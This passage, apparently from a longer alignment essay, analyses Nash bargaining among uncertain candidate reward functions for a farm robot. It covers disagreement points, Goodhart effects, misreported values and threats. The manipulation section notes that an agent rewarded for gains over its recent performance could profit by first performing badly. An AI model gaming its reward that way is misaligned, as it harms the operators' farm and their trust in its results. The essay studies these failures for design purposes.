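With two candidates, the pseudo-nadir normally equals the nadir. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) proves this when the two favourite policies are efficient, a condition that can fail when there are ties. Suppose the farm robot could spray everything twice, and the second pass killed no more insects but lowered R2's score to −10,000. Spraying once and spraying twice both score 10 under R1, so a search for R1's favourite might return either. If it returns spraying twice, the pseudo-nadir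 is (0, −10,000) while the nadir is still (0, −1000). The designer should break such ties by choosing the policy that scores higher under the other candidate.

With three or more candidates, the policy that is worst for one of them may not be the favourite of any. Suppose a third candidate, R3, measures running costs and gives 0 to inaction, −5 to B, −20 to A and −30 to C (targeted spraying, which takes a lot of labour). The three favourites are A, B and inaction, so the pseudo-nadir's entry for R3 is −20. But C is efficient, so the nadir's entry is −30. A designer who used the pseudo-nadir would rule out C, except as part of a lottery.

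Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, warn that the pseudo-nadir can lie on either side of the nadir. The nadir is hard to find because the search has to cover policies that are good for a few candidates and bad for the rest, and some of these policies turn out not to be efficient. According to *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), searching for one objective at a time cannot replace this work when there are more than two objectives. *Effective anytime algorithm for multiobjective combinatorial optimization problems* (2024) calls finding the nadir very difficult in general unless the whole frontier is known.

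The estimate can also change during the search. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* (2018) describes two ways this happens. A new solution may beat the one that currently sets an entry in the estimate, or it may score even worse on that objective while no known solution beats it on all the others. Most of this effort goes into extreme policies, which Binois and colleagues consider of little interest to someone who wants one balanced solution.

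Even with only two objectives, an approximate search can estimate the best and worst efficient values poorly. Mogami and Tanabe tested an algorithm that looks for efficient solutions near a target. When they defined the target region using each objective's range, the algorithm had great difficulty finding it, even if both objectives had the same scale. They attribute this to poor estimates of those values. They also cite earlier work in which algorithms that concentrate on a target region estimated the values worse than algorithms that explore the whole frontier, because they don't search for the extremes. An agent that mostly explores sensible policies would also estimate its nadir poorly.

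### The policy nobody would choose

Even an exact worst-outcome point can lead to a bad choice. With (0, −1000) as the disagreement point and equal credences, the farm robot follows A with probability 1/6 and C otherwise, which lowers the expected health of the farm from 7 to about −161.

At C, R1 gains 4 and R2 gains 1,007. Moving one percentage point of probability from C to A raises R1's gain by 1.5% and lowers R2's by 1%. The bargain depends on percentage changes, so probability moves to A until the two percentages are equal, which happens when A has probability 1/6.

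We now add policy D, which kills no insects and poisons the soil, scoring 0 under R1 and −10,000 under R2. B has the same R1 score and a far better R2 score, so the robot has no reason to follow D. But adding D moves the disagreement point, the minimum over all policies, to (0, −10,000). R2's gain at C grows to 10,007, and each percentage point of probability shifted from C to A lowers that gain by only 0.1%. The robot therefore chooses A, spraying everything, with certainty. A's gains are 10 and 9,000, a product of 90,000, while C's are 4 and 10,007, a product of about 40,000.

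R2 loses its influence because the stakes are highest under R2. D is a disaster under R2, so avoiding it counts as an enormous gain, and losing the farm hardly reduces that gain. Using the worst outcome as the disagreement point therefore makes the robot less cautious, even if caution was the reason for the choice. The robot optimises the insect count as if R1 were certainly right, so the Goodhart effect returns in full.

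The guarantee that each candidate gets at least its credence times its largest possible gain doesn't help much. If R2's worst value is −1000, the guarantee ensures R2 an expected score of only −495. If the worst value is −10,000, it ensures only −4,995, which A easily exceeds.

D need not be a policy that anyone has proposed. A learned reward function may give far too low a score to behaviour unlike anything in its training data, and a search for the minimum will tend to find such errors. A large error of this kind in R2 would remove its influence over ordinary decisions, where its scores might be accurate.

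### The grant-making example

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss the same problem for moral theories. In their example, a grant-maker called Abdullah has four applications and is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter morally or only humans do.

| Proposal | All creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
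| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Cash transfers are better than the rat research under both theories, so having the research as an option should not change Abdullah's decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the general condition independence of Pareto dominated alternatives. They find it compelling, and it is weaker than Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

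With equal credences, the method breaks this condition if the disagreement point is each theory's lowest score among all the proposals. Without the rat research, the point is (10, 0) and the bargain selects disease eradication, with gains of 5 and 9. With the rat research, the point is (−50, 0) and the bargain selects cash transfers, whose gains of 60 and 10 have a product of 600, compared with 585 for disease eradication. Adding the rat research therefore lowers the chosen proposal's score from 15 to 10 under the theory that rates the rat research worst. The choice would not have changed if the rat research had scored −30 or above under that theory.

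The product formula meets Nash's independence condition, but only for a fixed disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest a disagreement point that dominated options can't affect, such as the minimum over efficient options. In Abdullah's case, the point then stays at (10, 0) and he funds disease eradication, whether or not anyone applies to experiment on rats.

### Testing the remedy

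The remedy also works against D on the farm. D is not efficient, so the disagreement point stays at (0, −1000) and the probability of A stays at 1/6. But the remedy doesn't remove the gamble on A, because A has the highest insect count of any policy and is therefore efficient.

The remedy also fails if a disastrous policy scores even slightly higher than the alternatives under one reward function. Suppose spraying everything twice does kill a few more insects, so R1 scores it at 10.1 instead of 10. Spraying twice is now efficient, and the nadir moves to (0, −10,000). The robot doesn't spray twice, but the extra 0.1 under R1 raises the probability that it chooses A and sprays everything from 1/6 to 1. This is a serious weakness for an agent that is uncertain about its reward function, because the disasters designers worry about are often those that some mistaken reward function scores highly.

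Adding a candidate can have the same effect. Suppose a third candidate, with a credence of 1%, gives D a value of 1 and everything else a value of 0. This makes D efficient, so R2's disagreement value falls to −10,000. The robot then chooses A with probability 99% and D with probability 1%. Whether a policy is efficient doesn't depend on the credences, so even a very improbable candidate can move the nadir for the other candidates.

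The result also depends on how much the agent decides at once. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One theory gives much more weight to the donation, and the other gives much more weight to the killing. Their scores for the four combinations are as follows.

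| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny bargains once over all four combinations, the nadir is (−10, −10) and she chooses (9, 9), which follows each theory on the question where its stakes are higher. If she bargains over each question separately, each question has its own nadir and she tosses a coin both times. The expected result is (0, 0), nine points worse under both theories. Bargaining separately resets the disagreement point for each question, which removes the information about which question matters more under each theory.

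### Range normalisation

Range normalisation rescales each candidate so that its worst policy is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, then averages the candidates by credence. It uses no disagreement point, but it relies on the same minimum, so it has the same weakness. In the grant-making example with equal credences, it funds disease eradication when the rat research is not an option and cash transfers when it is, as the bargain does.

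*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* gives an intuitive reading of range normalisation. If someone who wanted to make your utility as low as possible were about to take over a decision, you would give up some utility to make the decision yourself. Range normalisation divides each utility function by the most you would give up. On the farm, this amount is 10 for R1 and 1,010 for R2. Adding D leaves R1's amount at 10 but raises R2's to 10,010, so every ordinary difference in farm health counts for about a tenth as much as before.

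The two methods react differently as the worst R2 score falls.

| Lowest R2 score in the set | Nash bargain: chance of A | Range normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 17% | C |
| −1500 | 41% | C |
| −2000 | 66% | A |
| −10,000 | 100% | A |

Range normalisation has fixed weights, so it switches from C to A all at once, at a score of about −1,668. Bargaining leads to gambling much earlier, at about −664, because C achieves nearly all of R2's possible gain but only 40% of R1's, which gives R1 extra weight. Range normalisation is therefore the safer method in the original farm example.

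Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that range normalisation can also use only efficient options, and they judge the two approaches about equally good in this respect. Another version takes the range over all possible options, not just those available now. This stops a new application from changing the range, but they note that the result still depends on which dominated options are in the larger set.

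### Making extreme values matter less

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* also describes a milder method that replaces the hostile decision-maker with a random choice among the outcomes. For the five original farm policies, this gives R1 about 29 times the weight of R2 per point, well below the ratio of 168 at which averaging switches to A. Adding D raises the ratio to about 245, so the robot still sprays everything. A reader's comment on the post suggests sampling random actions and setting the zero at the tenth percentile instead of the minimum. In a large sample, a single policy like D would hardly affect this zero, but many variants of D would.

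Using ranks limits the effect of extreme values more. In their 2019 paper, Binois and colleagues replace each objective's values with ranks, take last place as the disagreement point, and choose the solution with the best minimum rank. On the farm, C and the current routine tie for first place under this rule, and A comes last. Adding D doesn't change the tie, because a policy in last place gets the same rank however bad it is. The drawback is that ranks don't reflect how much is at stake. A would have the same rank under R2 if it scored −1 instead of −1000.

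In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, a later version of their work, Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every group's rewards instead of subtracting the minimum. The constant is large enough to keep all values positive, so the disagreement point lies below every possible reward and there is no need to search for the worst answer. They acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies. A very large constant brings the result close to ordinary averaging.

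A designer could also replace the worst outcome with a stated limit. Binois and colleagues suggest this for objectives that matter more than others, with each party naming, before the bargain begins, the lowest value it would accept. On the farm, with R1's entry at 0, any limit for R2 between −664 and 4 makes the robot choose C with certainty, whether or not D is on the list. The designer should tie the limit to an outcome, such as the loss of one field. But to choose that outcome, the designer must judge how much damage is acceptable, which the worst-outcome point seemed to make unnecessary.

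## A random dictator as the disagreement point

A designer who would rather not state how much damage is acceptable can derive the disagreement point from the credences instead. Imagine drawing one candidate reward function at random, with its credence as the probability, and following the policy that scores highest under it. The random-dictator point lists the expected value of this draw under each candidate. If π<sub>j</sub>* is candidate j's favourite policy, candidate i's entry is

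$$d_i = \sum_j p_j\, V_i(\pi_j^*)$$

On the farm, R1 (insects killed) ranks A (spraying everything) first, and R2 (the health of the farm) ranks B (natural predators only) first. With equal credences, the draw is a coin toss between A and B, worth (5, −495). The robot uses these values only as the baseline for measuring gains in the bargain, and doesn't have to toss the coin.

### Tied favourites

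The formula assumes that each candidate ranks a single option first. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the disagreement point is undefined if one moral theory ranks several options joint first and another rates those options differently, but they set the problem aside. Reward functions often have such ties. For example, a reward of 1 for finishing a job by noon gives the same score to every policy that finishes by noon, including those that cause damage along the way.

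If the farm robot can also spray everything twice, which gives the same insect count but scores −10,000 under R2, a search for R1's favourite policy might return that one. R2's entry in the disagreement point would then fall from −495 to −4,995, and the bargain would choose A with certainty. It would also choose A with certainty if drawing R1 led to spraying twice only 30% of the time.

A designer can break ties by using R2 to choose among R1's highest-scoring options. With more than two candidates, a second random draw can pick which one to use next, a procedure that voting theorists call random serial dictatorship. Tie-breaking doesn't help with near ties. If R1 gave spraying twice a score of 10.1, that would be its only highest-scoring option, and the robot would again choose A with certainty.

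### What the draw guarantees

The bargain excludes negative gains, so every candidate reward function scores at least as high as it would on average under a fair draw. The robot could also follow the draw itself, so a solution always exists if the robot may use lotteries. Old scores copied from a better season don't guarantee a solution, because the robot may no longer be able to match them.

With a random dictator, a candidate's influence grows with its credence. Suppose a robot divides ten hours between two tasks, and the candidates favoring them have credences of 60% and 40%. Drawing a dictator at random gives the first candidate an expected 6 hours and the second 4. This is already efficient, so bargaining leaves it unchanged, whereas maximizing the average reward would give all ten hours to the first task. No candidate has an absolute veto. The candidate that gives 0 to inaction and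 −1 to everything else stopped the robot completely when inaction was the disagreement point, but with a random dictator and a credence of 1%, it makes the robot stand idle with a probability of only about 1.5%.

The point also needs no common scale, because finding a favourite takes only that candidate's own ranking.

### From the moral parliament to the lottery ticket

The idea comes from work on moral uncertainty. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a person torn between moral theories should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 20% of the votes has a 20% chance of winning. Even a small group then affects the expected result, so the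 others have a reason to seek a compromise with it, whereas under an ordinary vote a theory with 51% of the delegates would decide everything.

Proportional chances voting differs from a random dictator, although the mathematics is similar. Delegates bargain before they vote, so they may vote for a compromise that is nobody's favourite. In Nash bargaining terms, the random dictator is the fallback, while proportional chances voting covers the whole procedure, including the agreement.

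When a decision has only a few distinct options, Kaczmarek and colleagues use an explicit lottery as the fallback. Each theory holds a ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in that theory, and the theories can make contracts before the draw. In their example, floodwater threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. One theory values a canary's life as much as a giraffe's, and the other values it a quarter as much.

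| Option | Canaries count equally | Canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

With equal credences, the draw is a coin toss between the first two options, worth 15 under one theory and 7.5 under the other. Blocking neither shaft is better under both theories, and it is the Nash bargain. A designer hopes for this kind of case, where a compromise scores well under every candidate.

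For money and other divisible resources, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a share of the budget instead of a chance to be dictator. For example, a donor gives half the money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, because each is one theory's favourite. Each charity scores 10 under the theory that favours it and −10 under the other, so the two halves cancel out and the fallback is (0, 0). Malaria nets score 3 under both theories, and bargaining from this fallback moves all the money to them. Candidate reward functions would have just as much to gain from bargaining if their favourite options cancelled each other out.

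Such gains may be uncommon when each candidate has a specialised favourite. The *Moral Parliament Tool*, a program from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, divides a budget among hypothetical charity projects according to several worldviews. When its developers entered views from a survey of the effective altruism community, Nash bargaining with proportional budget shares as the disagreement point gave much the same result as spending each share separately according to its own worldview.

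### The trouble with favourites

On the farm, C (targeted spraying) scores 4 under R1, one point less than the random draw, so the bargain rules out always choosing C. To bring R1 up to 5, the robot has to choose A at least one time in six. To keep R2 from falling below its disagreement value of −495, it can choose A at most 49.9% of the time. Because the credences are equal and this stretch of the frontier is straight, the bargain lies halfway between these limits, so the robot chooses A with probability 33% and C otherwise. The expected values are about 6 under R1 and −328 under R2.

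The guarantee holds, since −328 is better than −495, but it only ensures a better result than a coin toss that ruins the farm half the time. The inaction point and plain averaging both led to C with certainty.

With two candidates, we can quickly check whether a policy beats the draw by rescaling each reward function so that its own optimal policy scores 1 and the other candidate's optimal policy scores 0. To pass, the policy must score at least each candidate's credence on that candidate's scale. C scores 0.4 for R1 and 0.997 for R2, so it passes only if R1's credence is between 0.3% and 40%.

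| Credence in R1 | Random-dictator point | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (1, −91) | 0% |
| 30% | (3, −293) | 0% |
| 40% | (4, −394) | 16% |
| 50% | (5, −495) | 33% |
| 60% | (6, −596) | 49% |
| 90% | (9, −899) | 89% |

Averaging still picks C at a credence of 90%.

The deeper problem is that the robot finds each favourite by searching hard for the policy that maximises an imperfect reward function, which produces a Goodhart effect. It finds A, for example, by searching for the highest possible insect count. Bargaining is supposed to keep the robot away from such policies, but this disagreement point makes them the standard that any compromise has to beat.

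R1's entry in the disagreement point is what moves the robot away from C. If the point were (0, −495), the robot would still choose C. If a fault in R1 raised its score for A from 10 to 20, R1's entry would double to 10 and the chance of A would rise to 44%. With a faulty score of 100, the chance would be 49%. An error that inflates a candidate's score for its favourite option therefore strengthens that candidate's bargaining position.

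Errors shared between candidates can have a larger effect. In a separate run of the *Moral Parliament Tool*, Rethink Priorities multiplied by ten the assumed scale of a project to raise awareness of existential threats. Many more worldviews then strongly favoured the project, as did Nash bargaining, but not approval voting, which tends to reward broad acceptability.

A random dictator gives some protection against extreme values. A policy that no candidate ranks first can't move the disagreement point, so adding D (which kills no insects and poisons the soil) changes nothing. If a third candidate with a credence of 1% ranks D first, R2's entry falls to about −590, but the chance of A stays at about 33%. With the minimum over efficient policies as the disagreement point, the same candidate raised the chance of A to 99%. However, the robot now also chooses D about 1% of the time, which is a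 lot for a candidate that is almost certainly wrong.

The same insensitivity is a fault when the extreme value is real. If A scored −10,000 under R2 instead of −1000, the chance of A would still be 33%, because R2's fallback would also become about ten times worse and the two changes would nearly cancel.

Banning lotteries doesn't help, because no single policy beats the draw under both R1 and R2. A does not beat it under R2, and B, C, the current routine and inaction do not beat it under R1. There is then no agreement, and a robot that acts on its fallback sprays everything half the time.

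The result also depends on whether the product uses the credences as exponents. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the exponents out because, in their account, the credences already determine the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt keep them, so with this disagreement point the credences count twice. Without the exponents, duplicate candidates can change the result. If a designer lists R2 twice, with a credence of one quarter each time, the disagreement point stays the same, but the chance of A falls from 33% to 28%.

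### Splitting the budget or tossing a coin for it

In the ten-hour example, a robot can reach (5, 5) by spending five hours on each task or by tossing a coin to choose one task and spending all ten hours on it. Both methods give the same Nash product.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to this with the example of James, who has a fixed budget to spend on poverty or animal welfare. He knows what the money would achieve, but not how to weigh one cause against the other. Poverty relief is far better value than animal welfare under one of his theories and far worse under the other. Each theory's value rises linearly with the money spent on its cause. Many people in James's position feel strongly drawn to splitting the money.

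Bargaining seems to support splitting the budget. If each theory's disagreement value is its worst outcome, the bargain gives poverty relief a share equal to the credence in the theory that favours it. But a lottery that gives poverty relief the entire budget with that probability is an equally good solution, so bargaining doesn't explain why splitting is appealing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think averaging handles the case better. Either the values don't really rise linearly with funding, in which case averaging can recommend a split too, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one cause.

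They also consider a defence of randomising. If many people in James's position each toss a coin, the total will be divided between the causes by the law of large numbers, so it doesn't matter whether individuals split or toss. They reply that this uses an answer about moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. They would first settle what one uncertain person should do, and only then ask which rules work well when many people follow them.

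Even if we accept its premises, the defence fails for robots when the losses are severe. If a thousand farm robots each independently had a 33% chance of spraying everything, they would ruin about 330 farms. If they all used the same random number, they would ruin every farm or none.

A reward function with diminishing returns would distinguish a split from a toss. Suppose each candidate's reward is the square root of the hours spent on its task. Five hours each then gives both candidates 2.24, while a toss for all ten gives each an expected 1.58. The random-dictator point becomes (1.58, 1.58), and the bargain chooses the even split. So a designer who wants the robot to prefer dependable compromises has to put that preference into the reward functions, because the product won't add it.

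### Bargaining as if there were a draw

Newberry and Ord accept that a real draw could select an option that almost every delegate rejects. They propose that the delegates bargain and vote as if chance will decide, and that the option with the most votes then wins. Real politicians would notice the deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so they needn't know about it. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a similar rule as one of two versions of their proposal. If the theories agree on a definite action, the person takes it, and otherwise the person takes the action that the lottery would most probably have selected.

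Their test case is a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless someone pushes a man in front of it. A theory with 10% credence requires pushing him, and a theory with 90% credence forbids it. There is nothing to trade, so the literal version gives a 10% chance of pushing the man, and the revised version gives none. One of the three philosophers finds the literal version plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

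On the farm, the revised rule improves on a lottery of 33% A and 67% C by choosing C with certainty. But it gives up the guarantee, since R1 gets 4, less than its expected value of 5 under the random draw. The rule also switches abruptly to spraying everything once R1's credence passes about 60%, because A then becomes the more probable policy.

The result can also depend on how the designer lists the policies. If C came in three versions with identical scores, the bargain could split its 67% evenly among them, leaving A with the largest single share. If the robot can't bargain over lotteries, there is no agreement, A and B tie at one half, and the rule permits either.

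### Restricted and milder dictators

The designer can also restrict which policies a dictator may choose. If A is excluded from the draw, R1's favourite becomes C, while R2's remains B. The disagreement point is then (2, 8.5), which is already on the frontier, so the outcome of the bargain is a coin toss between B and C. A is therefore ruled out even if the bargain is still allowed to select it. However, someone has to decide which policies are acceptable, and a designer who already knows that A is unacceptable has settled much of what the bargain was meant to settle.

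People have used restricted lists, but for reasons other than guarding against Goodhart effects. Newberry and Ord select the parliament's motions by common sense, mainly to keep the decision manageable. In the *Moral Parliament Tool*, worldviews can fund only projects that the user has selected from a list, which Rethink Priorities wrote to bring out differences between worldviews.

A milder dictator stops short of the best score, for instance by picking at random from the best tenth of a large pool of ordinary policies. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues that showed a Goodhart effect, the true reward rose before it fell, which suggests that stopping early can keep some of the benefit without the worst of the harm.

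Suppose the pool has a thousand policies, and R1's best hundred are A and 99 that resemble C. R1's dictator then chooses A with probability 1% and C otherwise. If R2's dictator still chooses B, the disagreement point is about (2.03, 3.47), and the bargain is C with certainty. The same bargain results whenever R1's dictator chooses A between 0.6% and 33% of the time. A small chance of A works better than none here because it lowers the value of the draw under R2 enough to make an agreement possible.

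This depends heavily on the pool. If policies like A made up 4% of it, they would fill 40% of R1's best tenth, and the robot would spray everything with probability 3%. Adding useless policies to the pool also changes which ones count as the best tenth, so options nobody would choose can again affect the result. The guarantee is also weaker, because each candidate is now assured only of the value of a mild draw, which may be well below what its favourite policy would have contributed.

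The crudest fix is to drop any candidate whose optimal policy is catastrophic under another. On the farm, this removes R1 and leaves the robot with B, which kills no insects. Keeping R1 in the bargain but excluding it from the draw gives the same result, because the disagreement point becomes (0, 10) and only B scores at least 10 under R2. Either way, the robot can no longer choose C, the compromise between the two reward functions.

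"Catastrophic" is also hard to define without a common scale. A has the lowest score under R2, but B shares the lowest score under R1. To treat only A as a catastrophe, the designer needs some other standard, such as inaction. B scores the same as inaction under R1, while A scores 1,000 points below it under R2. A mistaken candidate that scores every useful policy as a disaster could cause the designer to drop the right one. Nobody seems to have tested mild dictators or this kind of exclusion in a Nash bargain among reward functions.

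## How the disagreement point can be manipulated

People, the agent and accidents can all shift the disagreement point, from which a bargain measures gains. People who supply candidate reward functions or feedback may exaggerate. The agent can change its own fallback by acting before the bargain, and an accident such as a faulty valve can also change it. Economists have mostly studied people who distort a bargain on purpose. Their results also apply to reward functions, which have no intentions, because the chosen policy depends only on the numbers used in the bargain and not on why they changed.

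### Misreported values

When a robot divided ten hours between two tasks, each candidate's reward was the number of hours spent on its task. Suppose the first candidate has diminishing returns instead, so that x hours give a reward of √x. The second's reward is unchanged, the credences are equal and the disagreement point is (0, 0). At five hours each, moving an hour from the first task to the second lowers the first candidate's reward by about 11% and raises the second's by 20%. The bargain therefore gives the first task only 3.33 hours.

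More generally, if the first candidate values x hours at x<sup>a</sup>, the Nash product is

$$x^{a p_1}\,(10-x)^{p_2}$$

so the exponent a has the same effect as multiplying the credence by a. A square-root candidate with a credence of 1/2 gets as much time as a linear one with a credence of 1/3, and it would need a credence of 2/3 to get five hours. A reward function with realistic diminishing returns therefore loses influence to a cruder one.

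Someone who wants more time for the first task can exploit this by claiming that its returns never diminish. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved that this is the best lie when two people divide a single good. As Kıbrıs (2002) explains in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, each person does best, whatever the other reports, by claiming that their returns diminish as little as others will believe. If both claim that their returns never diminish, they split the good equally.

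Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, analyzes a case with the same proportions as the ten-hour example. Honest reports give a third to the party with diminishing returns and two thirds to the party with linear returns. When both may lie, they get half each. Only the first party gains from lying, because the other's returns are already linear and it has nothing to exaggerate. Gómez then lets the parties claim increasing returns as well, and there is no longer a single best lie. Many divisions become stable, giving the first party anywhere from a quarter to a half, and whoever commits to a report first can choose among them.

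Accidental distortion is probably a bigger risk for a designer than lying. One team may build diminishing returns into its reward function while another team doesn't think of it. Asking people about lotteries can reveal the difference. Under √x, five certain hours are better than a coin toss between ten hours and none, while under x the two are equally good. Asking people to compare definite outcomes won't reveal it, since both functions rank every number of hours in the same order.

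With several goods to divide, people can misreport which goods they prefer as well as how quickly their returns diminish. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, treats the choice of reports as a game and looks for its Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only their own report. Under a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, any division that people could reach by trading at market prices from equal incomes, given their true preferences, is also an equilibrium outcome of this game. That is fairly reassuring, though Kıbrıs adds that other equilibria can be inefficient. The reassurance also depends on each party adjusting its misreports to everyone else's, which a badly fitted reward function does not do.

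### How far a lie can go

Fixing the disagreement point from outside does not stop parties from lying. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, Armstrong (2013) argues that a party who knows everyone's preferences can make the bargain select any single outcome that both parties prefer to the disagreement point, by claiming that every other outcome is worse than that point. Because the Nash bargain can also select lotteries over outcomes, the liar may have to greatly exaggerate how bad the other outcomes are.

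In the farm example, with inaction at (0, 0) as the disagreement point, honest reports lead to C (targeted spraying). Suppose the person who supplies the data for R2 (the health of the farm) dislikes all spraying and reports a health of −90 for both C and the current routine, instead of 7 and 8 respectively. The robot then follows B (natural predators only) with probability 95% and C with probability 5%. The true expected health rises from 7 to 9.85, and the expected insect count falls from 4 to 0.2. Armstrong finds that if both sides lie like this, the usual result is the disagreement point, so the robot would do nothing.

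The fixed fallback still limits the damage. If R2 is reported honestly, no false report about R1 (insects killed) can raise the probability of A (spraying everything) above 1%, because expected health would then fall below 0.

Armstrong leaves open how much harm small lies do. In the farm example they do none, because C sits at a sharp corner of the frontier and the robot keeps choosing C as long as its reported health is at least 5. On a straight frontier, as in the ten-hour example, even a small lie shifts the split slightly.

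A stronger defence is to let a random draw decide. *Lying in negotiations*, a 2014 essay in which Armstrong extends the result to all bargaining solutions, suggests that only variants of a random dictator are immune to lying. When a draw decides everything, a false report can only make the result worse for the person who made it. But the essay notes that such rules allow little gain from trade. On the farm, a real draw would ignore C and spray everything half the time.

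Designers can get some protection more easily by requiring every candidate to have the same shape of returns. Kıbrıs points out that a planner could restrict people to linear reports, which removes the incentive to exaggerate but also leaves real diminishing returns out of the bargain. Designers could also collect the feedback before anyone knows how the bargain will use it, but then they can't ask the same people follow-up questions.

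### Changing the fallback before the bargain

When the disagreement point was the current routine, worth (1, 8), the farm robot's bargain was a lottery between B and C worth (1.83, 8.63). Suppose an insecticide salesman first persuades the operators to spray heavily for a season. The routine now kills more insects but leaves the farm in poor health, so it is worth (3, 1). C is better than this routine under both candidates, and the bargain is now C with certainty, worth (4, 7). The heavy spraying has raised R1's result by 2.17 and lowered R2's by 1.63. An accident such as a leaking valve could have had the same effect.

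Neglect alone would also have moved the bargain to C if the insect count had stayed at 1 and the farm's health under the routine had fallen from 8 to 4.75 or lower. The candidate that scores the farm's health would then have lost influence because that health had declined.

This matters most if the agent's training rewards the Nash product itself. With the routine at (1, 8), the bargain has a Nash product of 0.72. If the routine deteriorates to (1, 1), the product at C is 4.24, although the farm ends up less healthy than it would have been. A robot rewarded for gains over its own recent performance can therefore earn more by performing badly beforehand. Training can produce this behaviour without any malice on the robot's part, because it favours whatever raises the score.

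A change that improves the fallback for everyone can still leave one party worse off after bargaining. A reader's comment on Armstrong's essay *Gains from trade* describes two traders under a rule that gives everything to whoever starts out slightly richer. The richer trader would turn down an offer that enriches both if the other would end up ahead. Nash bargaining has a milder version of this problem. In the ten-hour example with linear candidates, moving the fallback from (0, 0) to (1, 4) improves it for both but reduces the first task's share from 5 hours to 3.5, so anyone speaking for the first candidate would have a reason to block the change.

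The comment's remedy is to fix the default before the offer arrives. For the farm, this means writing down the fallback before the robot or the salesman can affect it. Since stored scores go out of date, the designer should store the old routine with a record of the farm at that time, and simulate the routine under this year's weather. Starting the simulation from the farm as it is now would make any damage already done part of the fallback. This method requires a model good enough to simulate a whole season from an old starting point.

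The operators could avoid much of the modelling by using data from somewhere the robot cannot reach. For example, they could run a similar farm by hand and use its results as the disagreement point. The point would then reflect events that affect both farms, such as a frost, but not the robot's work on its own land. However, the operators would have to pay for the second farm, which would never match the first exactly, and spray drifting across the fence would still let the robot affect the data.

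### Repeated bargaining from a moving status quo

Some agents bargain repeatedly, each time using their latest behaviour as the new disagreement point. If nothing happens between rounds, the process stops once the behaviour is efficient. It can start again whenever something goes wrong.

Suppose the ten hours are split 5/5 and a fault then wastes one of the second task's hours. The disagreement point is now (5, 4), and the next bargain divides the recovered hour equally, which makes the split 5.5/4.5. If the same fault recurs before each round, the split reaches 9/1 after eight rounds. Every round looks fair, because neither candidate does worse than at the latest disagreement point. If the disagreement point had been fixed at (0, 0), the split would have returned to 5/5 each time.

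If the faults hit both tasks equally often, the losses cancel on average, but the split still wanders instead of returning to 5/5. Someone who can cause faults in only one task could push the split all the way to one side.

The order in which options appear can also change the outcome. Suppose the farm robot starts from inaction and the predators arrive before the targeted sprayer. The robot adopts B, which improves the farm's health without lowering R1. When the sprayer arrives, R2's fallback is already 10, so the bargain rules out C. If the sprayer arrives first, the robot adopts C and keeps it when the predators come. It also chooses C if both arrive together. Whoever schedules the deliveries can therefore choose between B and C. *Gains from trade* raises a similar question, whether the order in which parties meet affects the outcome of repeated deals, and calls it the most important one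 for further research.

Keeping the original disagreement point for every round removes both problems. But it leaves earlier improvements unprotected, so a candidate that gained in one round may lose some of that gain in the next. People who have planned around the robot's current behaviour may find that hard to accept.

### Threats

So far, we have assumed that the bargainers don't choose the disagreement point. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's bargaining theory to situations in which they do. Each player chooses what to do if the talks fail, and these choices together determine the disagreement point used to calculate the Nash bargain. Because players choose these actions to influence the final agreement, they may pick ones they would hate to carry out.

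The ten-hour formula shows what they would aim for. Rearranged, it reads

$$u_1 = 10p_1 + (1-p_1)\,d_1 - p_1 d_2$$

When both sides have equal credence, a side gains as much by taking an hour from the other's fallback as by adding an hour to its own. A side with 90% credence gains nine times as much by taking an hour as by adding one. The side with the higher credence therefore has the stronger incentive to make threats.

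Suppose two teams of robots each work on one of the tasks. Without an agreement they get in each other's way, and each completes only 4 hours of useful work. Team 1 could also block team 2 completely, but it would lose half an hour of its own useful work.

| If the talks fail | Fallback | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams work | (4, 4) | 5 / 5 |
| Team 1 blocks team 2 | (3.5, 0) | 6.75 / 3.25 |

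By threatening to block, team 1 gains almost two hours, although it would rather work than block if the talks failed. Team 2 accepts 3.25 hours, less than the 4 it would have had with no agreement and no threat. Treutlein shows more generally that a bargain from Nash's threat point can leave a player worse off than an ordinary equilibrium would.

The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor (2022) argues in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that rules of this kind encourage players to invent ever nastier ways to hurt each other. If an action costs you nothing and your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid it, it is worth $500 to you in the settlement. Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options can never hurt a player. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, a driver whose car has no steering wheel does well because any sensible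 opponent swerves. If that car had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that they take turns swerving.

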